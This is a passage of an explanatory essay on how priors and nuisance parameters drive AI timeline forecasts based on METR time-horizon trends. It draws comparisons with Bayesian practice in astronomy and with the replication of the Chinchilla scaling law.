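# How much of an AI timeline forecast is data and how much is prior: nuisance parameters in the extrapolation of compute and capability trends

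## How a forecast averages over assumptions, and how a prior can survive the data

An AI timeline is a forecast of the date at which artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists several forecasting methods: surveys of experts, prediction markets, models built on computing power, and extrapolation of measured trends. The last two calculate a date from trends in the computing power ("compute") used to train models, in the models' prediction error, or in their test results. To turn a trend into a date, the forecaster also has to supply numbers that nobody has measured. Sarma and colleagues judge that uncertain parameters of this sort dominate the output of one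 influential model, which Tom Davidson published in 2023.

Forecast dates for AI can move quickly. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Until then, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put even odds on its arrival before 2029. Statisticians in astronomy know that an average over many uncertain assumptions can reflect the starting guesses more than the data, and the same could be true of these dates.

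### The simplest forecast

The simplest timeline forecast is a multiplication:

months remaining = doublings still needed × months per doubling

Forecasters usually count doublings of the time horizon of the best AI systems, which is the length, in human working time, of tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimates it from success rates on software tasks of known human duration. Some forecasters instead count doublings of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an exponential extension of METR's time-horizon trend, then uses a "guess" about the horizon that corresponds to full automation of coding, before adding refinements.

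Measurements constrain the doubling time fairly well. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates it at 131 days (about 4.3 months) for the trend since 2023, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's task results with a different statistical model and also found 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The two intervals imply standard errors of about 0.45 and 0.36 months respectively. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

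The number of doublings still needed depends on the required level, the horizon that an AI must have before the milestone arrives, which nobody can observe until then. In *Timelines Forecast*, the model behind the AI 2027 scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each guessed this level for an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers. Lifland's guess was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was a month and a half, with a range from 16 to 4,000 working hours. Those ranges span about 14 and 8 doublings, equivalent to standard deviations of 5.4 and 3.1 doublings.

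Even the starting point depends on whose tasks one counts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. The benchmark horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 22 months at the current pace.

### Averaging over what is not known

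*Bayesian inference* (Loredo and Wolpert, 2024) sets out for astronomers the standard Bayesian terms for combining such inputs. Before looking at any test results, a forecaster might think the doubling time could be anything from two months to two years, with some values likelier than others. This is the prior. The likelihood is how probable the observed results would be for each possible doubling time. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is one, gives the posterior, which is the forecaster's belief after seeing the data. When data are plentiful, the likelihood has a sharp peak, and two forecasters with quite different priors end up with nearly the same posterior. When data are sparse or there are too many parameters, the result still depends on what the analyst assumed. HEASARC's *Why priors matter, and when they don't*, a page in the manual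 for a program that astronomers use to fit X-ray spectra, describes both cases.

Neither the doubling time nor the required level is what the reader of a timeline wants to know. Both are nuisance parameters: quantities that must have a value before one can reach the answer, but are not themselves the question. The Bayesian way of dealing with them is to marginalise, which means to average the answer over all their values, each weighted by its probability. With *T* for the wait, η for the nuisance parameters together and *D* for the data, the rule is

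$$p(T \mid D) = \int p(T, \eta \mid D)\, d\eta$$

The probability of a particular wait is the sum of the probabilities of all the combinations of nuisance values that would produce that wait.

The following example shows how this affects the multiplication above. It uses round numbers to be easy to follow and is not a forecast. The starting horizon is 16 hours, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements beyond that length as unreliable on its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. The required level is 125 work-years, the figure Moss uses for the AI Futures Project's coding milestone. At 2,000 hours per work-year, that is about 15,600 times the starting level, or 14 doublings. The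 number of doublings has a standard deviation of 4, between Jurkovic's uncertainty and Lifland's. Each doubling takes 4.3 months, with Moss's standard error of 0.36.

The mean wait is 14 × 4.3, or 60 months. If the two inputs are independent, the variance of their product has three parts:

- from the required level, 4.3² × 4² = 296
- from the doubling time, 14² × 0.36² = 25
- from the two together, 4² × 0.36² = 2

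The total variance is 323, which gives a standard deviation of 18 months. About nine tenths of that variance comes from judgement about the required level.

Measuring the trend better therefore narrows the forecast very little. Halving the standard error of the doubling time, which would ordinarily take about four times as much data, would reduce the forecast's uncertainty from 18.0 months to 17.4. Knowing the doubling time perfectly would reduce it to 17.2. Halving the uncertainty about the required level would reduce it to 10, but no amount of further data from METR's tasks can do that.

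### Four routes by which a prior can rule the answer

The data carry no information about the required level, so statisticians would call it an unidentified parameter. METR's test results would have been just as probable if the required level were one month as if it were 1,200 years, so the likelihood is flat and the posterior equals the prior. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general form for models in which data inform only some parameters: once those are fixed, the data do not change belief about the rest, whatever the dataset. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) treats the limit of ever more data, where the data determine only which region the answer lies in and the prior determines how belief is distributed within it.

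We can learn something about the required level indirectly. If systems with a 16-hour horizon have not reached the milestone, the required level is above 16 hours. In the illustration, this rules out only values more than three and a half standard deviations below the mean, about one part in 4,000 of the prior, so it hardly matters. It would matter much more to someone who expected a required level of two or three days.

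When Moss fitted curves to METR's data, one of them had a parameter that the data did not identify, the finite date at which ability becomes infinite. The posterior for that date "didn't really move from the prior at all". This is the easiest of the four routes to detect, because it shows up when the prior and the posterior are plotted together.

A prior can also dominate a forecast when the data constrain a parameter, but too loosely for how far ahead the forecast extends. Extrapolation turns a small uncertainty in the parameter into a large one in the forecast. The forecast error caused by a wrong slope grows in proportion to the distance forecast, while the error caused by a wrong curvature grows with the square of that distance, which is why extrapolating a trend is so much harder than describing the years already observed.

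Suppose a forecaster plots three years of time horizons on a scale of doublings and fits the best straight line, but the true path bends upwards slightly, by 0.22*t*² doublings, where *t* is the number of years from the middle of the period. Over those three years, the path stays within a quarter of a doubling of the line, a difference of at most 19% in the horizon. Nobody would notice a gap that small, because the uncertainty in a single system's horizon is often a factor of two in each direction (METR, 2026). But five years after the data end, the path and the line are nine doublings apart. With this bend, the 14 doublings of the illustration take 39 months instead of 60. If the path bends downwards by the same amount, the horizon peaks after about five more doublings and never reaches the required level.

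Fits to real data show the same pattern. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data and reports that they "agree about the past but disagree strongly about the future". *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth, though it accepts that the latter is plausible. METR rejects the S-shaped curve as a poor fit because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it also notes that the left side of such a curve looks like an exponential. Small differences in the early data can therefore produce very different fitted ceilings.

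Timeline models often express the bend as a doubling factor *d*, the ratio of each doubling's duration to that of the one before. Growth is exponential at *d* = 1 and superexponential below 1. If the first of the 14 doublings takes 4.3 months, the whole series takes 33 months at *d* = 0.9 and 120 months at *d* = 1.1. METR warns, in a note on the limits of its metric, that there is little data on this parameter and that changing it can move the date of the first automated coder in the AI Futures Model between 2028 and 2050.

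Marginalising over a nuisance parameter favours answers that fit the data well, but it also favours answers that fit tolerably over a wide range of the parameter's values. This second tendency is a volume effect. Suppose an early date for a milestone fits the data very well, with a likelihood of 1, but only if the nuisance parameter lies in a band of width 0.1. A late date fits half as well, with a likelihood of 0.5, but across a band of width 0.4. If the prior on the nuisance parameter is flat, the late date gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the early date gets 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, so averaging favours the late date by two to one. Profile likelihood, which uses only the best-fitting nuisance value for each date, favours the early date by two to one. Loredo and Wolpert give a general approximation in which the marginal likelihood is roughly the profile likelihood times the width of the range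 that fits times the prior density there.

The effect can become extreme when there are many parameters. Loredo and Wolpert give the example of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most probable single sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but we would expect about 800 heads because far more sequences have about that many. The size of a region also depends on the units. HEASARC cautions that a flat prior across many powers of ten puts most of its weight at one end. A forecaster who knows only that the required level is between 16 and 250,000 hours might describe either a prior that is flat in hours or one that is flat in doublings as neutral. The prior that is flat in hours puts half its weight on the final doubling and gives a mean wait of 54 months, while the one that is flat in doublings gives a mean wait of 30 months.

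Marginalising can still be the right thing to do. In a classic problem that Loredo and Wolpert work through, an instrument of unknown precision measures each of many objects twice, so every new object adds its own nuisance parameter. As the pairs accumulate, the profile likelihood, rather than the marginal likelihood, converges on the wrong precision. A volume effect is legitimate if the widths of the priors reflect what the forecaster believes, but an artefact if the forecaster picked them for convenience.

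The last and simplest route is not to fit the model to data at all. The forecaster chooses a range for every parameter, and a computer draws a value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting spread of dates is a prior predictive distribution. Lifland and Jurkovic's model works this way. They looked at METR's trend when they chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9, so evidence influenced the forecast through their judgement. But an unfitted simulation has no likelihood to reweight combinations of parameters by how well they match the data. A draw that pairs a slow doubling time with steep acceleration implies that past progress was even slower, and it keeps its full weight even if the record contradicts it.

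*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical paper on runaway AI progress, uses an illustrative prior for a parameter *r*, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode. Under this prior, the chance that it does is 74%. If it does, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. This long tail comes from uncertainty about *r*, since randomness in the process itself produces only a short tail. According to the paper, such figures check the calculation but don't validate the prior.

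### Wrong models and honest ignorance

All of this assumes that some parameter values make the model true. If none do, the model is misspecified. Loredo and Wolpert point out that ignoring misspecification usually makes the constraints on the parameters artificially tight. The standard error of 0.36 months is correct if horizons grow exponentially at one constant rate. If they do not, it measures how precisely the data determine the average growth rate over the fitted years, and more data can shrink it without making the forecast more accurate.

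METR's doubling time is 196 days over 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At those rates, 14 doublings would take 90, 60 and 41 months, whereas the standard error allows for about five months either way. Doublings may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The input that counts as data in the illustration therefore also rests on an assumption about the shape of growth, so the share of judgement in the forecast is probably more than nine tenths.

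A wide forecast can still accurately reflect what the forecaster knows. If nobody knows the required level to better than a factor of 16 in either direction, which is what a standard deviation of four doublings means, then an 80% range of about three to seven years is accurate, and a narrower one would overstate what is known. Lifland and Jurkovic made a similar point in a disclaimer they added in December 2025, saying they thought intuitive judgement was necessary because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". It would be a mistake, however, to read the middle of the range as a measurement, because it depends on the forecaster's guess. Changing that guess from 14 doublings to 10 reduces the mean wait from 60 months to 43, even if no AI system has done anything new.

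Judging how much of a timeline rests on data requires knowing which parameters move the date and what constrains them. The parameters that move the date most may not be the ones that data constrain best. In the illustration, raising the required level by one standard deviation moves the date by 17 months, while raising the doubling time by one standard error moves it by five, and only the doubling time is constrained by a dataset.

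## The warning as astronomers state it: supernovae, galaxy surveys and flat priors

Loredo and Wolpert wrote their tutorial to persuade astronomers to average over nuisance parameters more often. In their view, averaging matters more in Bayesian statistics than Bayes's theorem does, because most scientific questions leave some detail open. They warn that a flat prior, which spreads probability evenly over every combination of values, can impose strong assumptions when there are many parameters. Analysts may think it assumes nothing because they formed their intuition on problems with one or two parameters.

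Some astronomers compare likelihood to temperature and probability to heat. A spark is hotter than a bath but holds far less heat, just as a small region of parameter values that fits very well can hold little probability. The mismatch grows with the number of parameters. If a model has 30 parameters, each with an independent bell-shaped prior, nearly every random draw lies about 5.4 standard deviations from the centre, even though the centre is the most probable point.

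Draws far from the centre bias the average answer only when the answer, or the fit to the data, depends on the parameters nonlinearly, as it does with powers and ratios. If the answer is a simple sum of the parameters, draws on opposite sides of the centre cancel, and the average equals the answer at the centre.

### What a flat prior assumes

Suppose an astronomer sorts galaxies into bins by brightness and wants to know what share of all galaxies belongs in each. A flat prior seems neutral because it treats every set of shares that adds up to 1 as equally probable. Loredo and Wolpert drew ten random sets from this prior with 5 bins. Some were roughly level, and others had one or two tall bins. When they drew ten sets with 30 bins, all of them looked nearly level.

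Under the flat prior, the chance that some bin holds more than half of the galaxies is *K*/2^(*K*−1). That is 31% with 5 bins and about one in 18 million with 30. An astronomer who uses the flat prior with 30 bins has therefore almost ruled out a dominant bin before counting any galaxies, even if they think one might well exist.

"Nearly level" depends on the scale of the plot, which runs from 0 to 1 in the tutorial. The 30 shares still vary a good deal relative to one another. Their average is 3.3%, their standard deviation is about the same, and the largest is typically around 13%. The flat prior therefore allows uneven histograms but gives almost no probability to one dominated by a single bin.

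To fix this, Loredo and Wolpert use a prior proportional to the product of the shares, each raised to the power α − 1. The flat prior has α = 1. They set α = 2/*K* for *K* bins, so that merging neighbouring bins gives the prior that the same rule would assign to the coarser histogram. With 30 bins, this prior gives about a 43% chance that one bin holds more than half of the galaxies.

The choice of prior matters little if an astronomer has at least a few galaxies in every bin and wants all 30 heights, because switching priors is equivalent to removing less than one galaxy from each bin. It can matter a great deal if the astronomer wants the height of a single bin and averages over the other 29. Loredo and Wolpert recommend that analysts "always look at samples from the prior", which would have exposed the problem here at once.

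### From the best fit to the average

The previous section described the volume effect with a worked example. Loredo and Wolpert derive it in general as follows. Let *s* be the quantity of interest and *b* a nuisance parameter whose prior *p*(*b*) does not depend on *s*. The marginal likelihood of *s* averages the joint likelihood over *b*:

$$M(s) = \int p(b)\,L(s,b)\,db$$

Now hold *s* fixed and find the value of *b* that fits best, written $b_{\text{best}}$. If the data constrain *b* much more tightly than the prior does, the prior is almost constant over the range of *b* that fits, so it can come out of the integral as the number $p(b_{\text{best}})$. What remains is the area under the likelihood curve, which is roughly its height times its width. The height, $H(s) = L(s, b_{\text{best}})$, is the profile likelihood. Writing $w(s)$ for the width gives

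$$M(s) \approx H(s) \times w(s) \times p(b_{\text{best}})$$

Averaging and profiling therefore agree when the prior is flat and the width is the same for every *s*. A two-dimensional bell curve has this constant width, which is why the difference doesn't appear in many textbook problems.

The width can vary for two reasons. In what Loredo and Wolpert call a "flaring" likelihood, the data determine *b* well at some values of *s* and poorly at others, so the region that fits widens towards one end, and the average moves towards that end. In a "banana-shaped" likelihood, the region that fits is a curved band. Even if the band is equally thick throughout, a cut through it in the *b* direction is longer where the band is steep than where it is level.

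Power laws produce banana-shaped contours because the data constrain a product or power of the parameters rather than each one separately. Suppose the data show only that *s* × *b* is 12, give or take 1. If *s* is 2, then *b* is 6, give or take 0.5. If *s* is 6, then *b* is 2, give or take 0.17. Both values of *s* fit perfectly, so their profile likelihoods are equal, but averaging over *b* with a flat prior favours *s* = 2 by three to one because its margin is three times as wide. This preference comes entirely from the scale on which the prior is flat. If the prior is flat in the logarithm of *b* instead, its density at *b* = 6 is a third of its density at *b* = 2, and the preference disappears.

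The derivation assumes that the data constrain the nuisance parameter. That assumption fails for an unidentified parameter, such as the required level in an AI timeline. The parameter's prior cannot be taken outside the integral as a constant, so the whole shape of the prior affects the answer.

### Why the best fit is no general cure

An analyst who distrusts the width factor can go wrong by dropping it and using the best-fitting nuisance values instead of averaging. The problem of paired measurements from the previous section, which Neyman and Scott published in 1948, shows how. The analyst wants to estimate σ, the standard deviation of the instrument's random errors, and each object's true value, μ, is a nuisance parameter.

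Call the two measurements of one object *x* and *y*. The best-fitting μ is their midpoint. Inserting it gives a profile likelihood for that pair proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^{2}}\exp\left[-\frac{(x-y)^2}{4\sigma^2}\right]$$

Multiplying over all the pairs and finding the peak gives an estimate of σ² equal to the average of (*x* − *y*)²/4. But *x* − *y* contains two independent errors, so (*x* − *y*)² averages 2σ². The estimate therefore converges on σ²/2 as the number of objects grows, and the analyst becomes increasingly confident that the instrument's errors are 29% smaller than they really are.

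The midpoint causes the trouble because it always lies at least as close to the two measurements as the true value does. Averaging over μ corrects for this. The range of μ that fits a pair has a width proportional to σ, so averaging multiplies the profile likelihood by σ and changes the factor in front from 1/σ² to 1/σ. The likelihood then peaks where σ² equals the average of (*x* − *y*)²/2, which converges on the correct value.

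For any one pair, the profile and marginal likelihoods overlap substantially. Over many pairs they diverge, because the discrepancy is in the same direction each time and so accumulates. Loredo and Wolpert give a realistic example from telescope images, where the estimated brightness of a faint star depends on its exact position, a nuisance parameter. For stars about six times brighter than the noise, averaging over position lowers the estimated brightness by only a percent or so. In a study that averages over a few hundred such stars, that shift would exceed the random error.

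Averaging works here because each pair of measurements constrains its own nuisance parameter, so the width factor comes from data. In the histogram with 30 bins, the flat prior caused the problem before any data were used. Neyman and Scott's problem is therefore a good argument against always replacing averages with best fits, but it doesn't support a prior on a quantity that nobody has measured.

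### Supernovae and dark energy

A case from cosmology shows what happens when the data cannot separate a nuisance parameter from the answer. Type Ia supernovae are exploding stars of similar peak brightness. Astronomers correct for most of the remaining differences by measuring how fast each one fades, and then infer that the fainter ones are farther away. In 1998 two teams reported that supernovae at high redshift, whose light has travelled for billions of years, looked fainter than they would in a universe containing only ordinary matter. They inferred a positive cosmological constant, the simplest form of dark energy, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate.

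The inference depends on ancient supernovae being as bright as recent ones. Neither team had found significant evidence of a change in brightness, which astronomers call evolution, and both assumed it was exactly zero. In *Type Ia Supernovae, Evolution, and the Cosmological Constant*, Drell, Loredo and Wasserman (2000) reanalysed the data with evolution as a nuisance parameter.

They modelled this evolution in two ways. In the first, the brightness of all the distant supernovae shifted by the same unknown amount. In the second, the shift grew smoothly with redshift *z*, as β ln(1 + *z*). Both priors were bell curves centred on no evolution. The constant shift had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 magnitudes (0.1 magnitudes is about a 10% difference in brightness). β had a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5, which is about 0.17 or 0.35 magnitudes at a redshift of 1.

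These widths were judgements with some basis. Nearby supernovae differ by 0.3 to 0.5 magnitudes before correction. In *Evolution of Type Ia Supernovae on Cosmological Time Scales*, Domínguez, Höflich and colleagues modelled the stars that explode and expected differences of about 0.2 magnitudes, while the entire signal of a cosmological constant is about 0.25. *The Cosmological Constant*, a review from 2000, listed intrinsic differences between near and distant supernovae as one of the two most worrying possibilities.

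Drell and colleagues compared a model in which the cosmological constant was exactly zero with one in which it was free, and reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' likelihoods, each averaged over that model's prior. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, it equals the odds between them afterwards. The teams had reported a probability of between 99.6% and 99.99% that the constant was positive. Drell and colleagues objected that anyone who had excluded negative values in advance would have got 100% whatever the data showed.

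The table gives the Bayes factors in favour of a nonzero constant. Each column uses a different method of correcting the supernovae's brightness, with the first two applied to one team's data and the third to the other's. "Flat" here means space without curvature, not a flat prior.

| Assumptions | Multicolour method | Template method | Stretch method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any curvature, no evolution | 5.4 | 86 | 6.8 |
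| Any curvature, weak evolution | 1.1 | 3.8 | – |
| Any curvature, stronger evolution | 0.7 | 1.2 | – |
| Flat space, no evolution | 21,000 | 2,500,000 | 5,000 |
| Flat space, weak evolution | 20 | 48 or 4.8 | 14 |
| Flat space, stronger evolution | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

One entry is 48 in the paper's results and 4.8 in its conclusions. When space is not assumed to be flat, a graph shows that the factor for the stretch method stays near 6.8 only if the standard deviation of β is at most about 0.1.

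Allowing for a plausible amount of evolution thus removed nearly all of the evidence unless space was flat. Even in flat space, a wide prior on evolution cut the odds from thousands or millions to one to little better than two to one. The supernova data could not settle how wide that prior should be, because they were almost equally probable with or without evolution (the Bayes factors comparing the two kinds of model were all close to 1).

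Drell and colleagues, crediting the statistician Harold Jeffreys, warn that this procedure could undermine any finding. An analyst who adds a nuisance effect of exactly the same form as the effect under study can always attribute the whole signal to the nuisance. Jeffreys's safeguard was to compare the average likelihoods of the models with and without the extra effect, which penalises unnecessary parameters. Here the comparison favoured neither model, so the decision depended on whether evolution was physically plausible, and at the time it was. *Type Ia Supernovae and their implications for cosmology*, another review from 2000, noted that nobody knew what kind of star system produces these explosions, and argued that without this knowledge one could not be fully confident that distant ones were the same as nearby ones.

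Leaving evolution out of the analysis could also mislead. Drell and colleagues simulated 200 supernovae in a universe with evolution but no cosmological constant, then analysed them as if they did not evolve. The estimates converged tightly on the wrong universe. The fit was excellent, with a standard test giving 201 where about 198 was expected, so nothing would have alerted the analyst to the mistake. When they allowed for evolution, the range of estimates included the truth. But it remained wide even with about four times as many supernovae as the published surveys had, so more data of the same kind could not separate evolution from a cosmological constant.

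The estimate of the universe's present expansion rate, however, hardly changed, because it depends mostly on nearby supernovae. The same nuisance parameter can make one conclusion unreliable while barely affecting another, which is a reason to check each output of a model separately.

Loredo and Wolpert recount that within a few years other cosmological observations had converged on flat space, and they judge that the discovery of dark energy became secure only then. According to the figures in the table, flatness alone would not have secured it if evolution had been strong. But in a flat universe the densities of matter and dark energy must add up to a known total, so independent estimates of the matter density give the amount of dark energy by subtraction, without using supernovae.

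### Galaxy surveys and the price of a remedy

Volume effects have since become a practical problem in surveys that map millions of galaxies. Cosmologists use these maps to estimate a few numbers, such as the density of matter, but to do so they must also fit many parameters that describe how galaxies form and that no theory predicts precisely.

*Debiasing inference in large-scale structure with non-flat volume measures* (Reeves, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) begins with an example simple enough to solve by hand. A single measurement depends on a parameter of interest θ and a nuisance parameter φ through the sum θ + φ + αθφ, where α is small. The true values of θ and φ are zero, and θ has a bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 1. For a given θ, the range of φ that fits the measurement has a width proportional to 1/(1 + αθ). This is the width factor from Loredo and Wolpert's approximation,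 and it is larger for negative θ. Averaging over φ therefore moves the mean of θ from 0 to about −α.

If α is 0.02, the shift is one fiftieth of a standard deviation, which is negligible. But if there are fifty such nuisance parameters, each with its own measurement and the same α, the shifts add up to a bias of a full standard deviation.

Reeves and colleagues found the same pattern in synthetic surveys, where they had chosen the true answer themselves. They kept the total volume of a survey fixed and divided it into one, two or four regions, each with its own 12 nuisance parameters. As the number of nuisance parameters rose from 12 to 48, the error in the strength of the density variations in the early universe grew from 0.4 to 0.9 standard deviations. In a larger synthetic survey with 84 nuisance parameters, and with dark energy free to change over time, the error reached 1.7 standard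 deviations. With a hundred times as much data, all the errors fell to about 0.1.

But waiting for more data may not help in practice. To use finer detail in the maps, cosmologists need more elaborate theory, which adds nuisance parameters. Reeves and colleagues count 10 at one level of approximation and 41 at the next, so the bias can grow even as the dataset grows.

The remedy is to give each combination of parameters an extra weight, larger where the data constrain the parameters more sharply. In the two-parameter case the weight is 1 + αθ, which cancels the width factor exactly. In the survey with 84 nuisance parameters, the weighting reduced the largest error from 1.7 standard deviations to 0.3, and a refined version reduced it to below 0.07.

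A drawback of this remedy is that the weight does not describe anybody's beliefs. Reeves and colleagues call it a choice about how to report a result, and the refined version depends on the best fit and therefore on the data. The remedy also requires a correct model and a posterior with one peak, close to a bell curve. They find that when the curvature is too strong, the bias stays large whichever weight they use. The remedy also could not fix a forecast that depends on an unidentified parameter, because the data do not constrain such a parameter anywhere.

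Ried Guachalla, Britt and colleagues (2024), in *Informed total-error-minimizing priors*, change the prior instead. They list several plausible ways the nuisance effect might behave and generate synthetic data for each, with known values of the cosmological parameters. Then they analyse every dataset with many candidate priors. They reject a prior if it moves any estimate too far from the true value (one large survey set the limit at 0.3 standard deviations). They also reject it if its 68% ranges contain the true value too rarely when they repeat the analysis with fresh noise. From the remaining priors, they choose the one with the smallest total error.

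In a trial on data from the Dark Energy Survey, this substantially reduced the volume effects. Ried Guachalla and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen prior is a tool for getting reliable cosmological estimates and no longer represents knowledge of the nuisance parameters, so the posterior for those parameters loses its meaning. The guarantee also covers only the behaviours listed as plausible. Their trial used two, one of which they describe as a common assumption that fails at the relevant scales.

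Whether anything needs fixing is partly a matter of principle. A strict Bayesian can reply that a posterior is what one should believe given the prior and the data, and that its 68% range need not contain the truth in 68% of repeated trials. Ried Guachalla and colleagues accept this, but observe that many readers of cosmology papers assume it does. In galaxy surveys, however, the priors on nuisance parameters are often only order-of-magnitude guesses, and a shift of one or two standard deviations caused by their shape gives no information about the universe.

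Profile likelihood avoids the dependence on volume, and some cosmologists now report it alongside the average. Reeves and colleagues reply that the best fit is itself slightly biased, and that repeating the fit for every value of the answer takes a lot of computing. Comparing the two results is still useful, because a large difference means that either the prior or the width of the fit is moving the answer, and the analyst can find out which.

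### What astronomers can check and forecasters cannot

General relativity, which is well tested, gives astronomers an equation for how bright a supernova should be at each redshift, for any mixture of matter and dark energy. Drell and colleagues were uncertain about the stars, but not about that equation. AI forecasters have no tested law connecting a system's time horizon to its ability to replace programmers, so they are unsure of the link as well as of the numbers that go into it. Loredo and Wolpert suggest adding explicit error terms when a model is only approximate, but an analyst needs some idea of how wrong the model might be to choose their size.

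Both remedies for volume effects also rely on synthetic data with known answers. A forecaster can do part of this, for example by generating artificial time horizons from a known growth curve, hiding the later years, and checking whether the method recovers them. This tests the extrapolation but not the required level, because there is no list of plausible levels based on earlier cases of the same milestone. The forecaster would have to invent the levels, so the test would only recover their own assumptions.

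Finally, astronomers can make new observations where the competing explanations disagree. Drell and colleagues found that evolution and a cosmological constant could mimic each other almost perfectly up to a redshift of 1, but that two of the matching models differed by about 0.8 magnitudes further out. Astronomers could look for more distant supernovae or measure the curvature of space by other means. A forecaster cannot observe the required level ahead of time, so the closest equivalent to the curvature measurement would be evidence about that level from a source other than time-horizon tasks.

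## Scaling laws: uncertain exponents and the quality of data

The error that language models make when they predict text, which developers measure in every training run, may provide evidence about the required level. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed using this error to bound the compute that human-level performance requires. Their employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, turned the proposal into a forecast called the Direct Approach. Its curve for the error is based on hundreds of experiments, while several of its other inputs come from an internal poll, so it is easy to see which of these inputs rest on data.

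A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is never completely predictable.

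### The Chinchilla law and its replication

In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the law

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. Training takes about 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOP), so the law also tells a developer how to divide a compute budget between size and data. The name "Chinchilla law" comes from the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their results.

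Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they read 245 training runs off a chart. They took model size and compute from each point's position, and estimated loss to within about 0.01 from its colour. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, which the law fitted badly.

| Parameter | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Standard error of the new estimate |
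|---|---|---|---|
| *E* | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| *A* | 406.4 | 482.0 | 124.6 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| *B* | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

One of the original paper's lead authors later traced the discrepancy to the fitting program, which had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the search stopped before it reached the best fit. The paper also added to the discrepancy by rounding β to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

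The early stopping, caused by a software setting, also made the confidence intervals far too narrow. Under the scaling law, the best model size for a compute budget *C* grows as *C*^*a*, with *a* = β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues reported that *a* lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 50 times as wide. They calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, reproduced this correction with a program that decodes the coordinates stored in a chart's file. Anyone who used the published interval in a forecast would have treated the exponent as almost exactly known.

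The next table shows both fits evaluated at four model sizes, each with 20 tokens per parameter. The "excess" is the predicted loss minus that fit's *E*.

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original fit | Loss, new fit | Excess, original fit | Excess, new fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.531 | 2.530 | 0.837 | 0.713 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.921 | 1.974 | 0.227 | 0.157 |
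| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.795 | 1.878 | 0.101 | 0.061 |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 1.719 | 1.829 | 0.025 | 0.012 |

At a billion parameters, well inside the range of the experiments, the losses predicted by the two fits agree to within 0.001. With ten billion times more compute, the predictions differ by 0.11. This is only about 6% of the total loss, but the excess loss differs by a factor of two.

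The two fits differ much more in the ratio of data to parameters they imply. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used 20, in line with their two other methods, and the new fit also gives about 20. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the original fit implies roughly 90 tokens per parameter and the new one 16. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the figures are roughly 200 and 13. The new fit's ratio is also uncertain, and Besiroglu and colleagues put it between 4 and 40 for models trained on 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

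### Why very different parameters fit equally well

The two values of *B* differ by a factor of five, yet the fits agree at a billion parameters. At 20 billion tokens, the data term is 0.477 in the original fit and 0.356 in the new one. This gap of 0.12 almost exactly cancels the difference between the two values of *E*, because runs at a single data size constrain only the sum of *E* and the data term.

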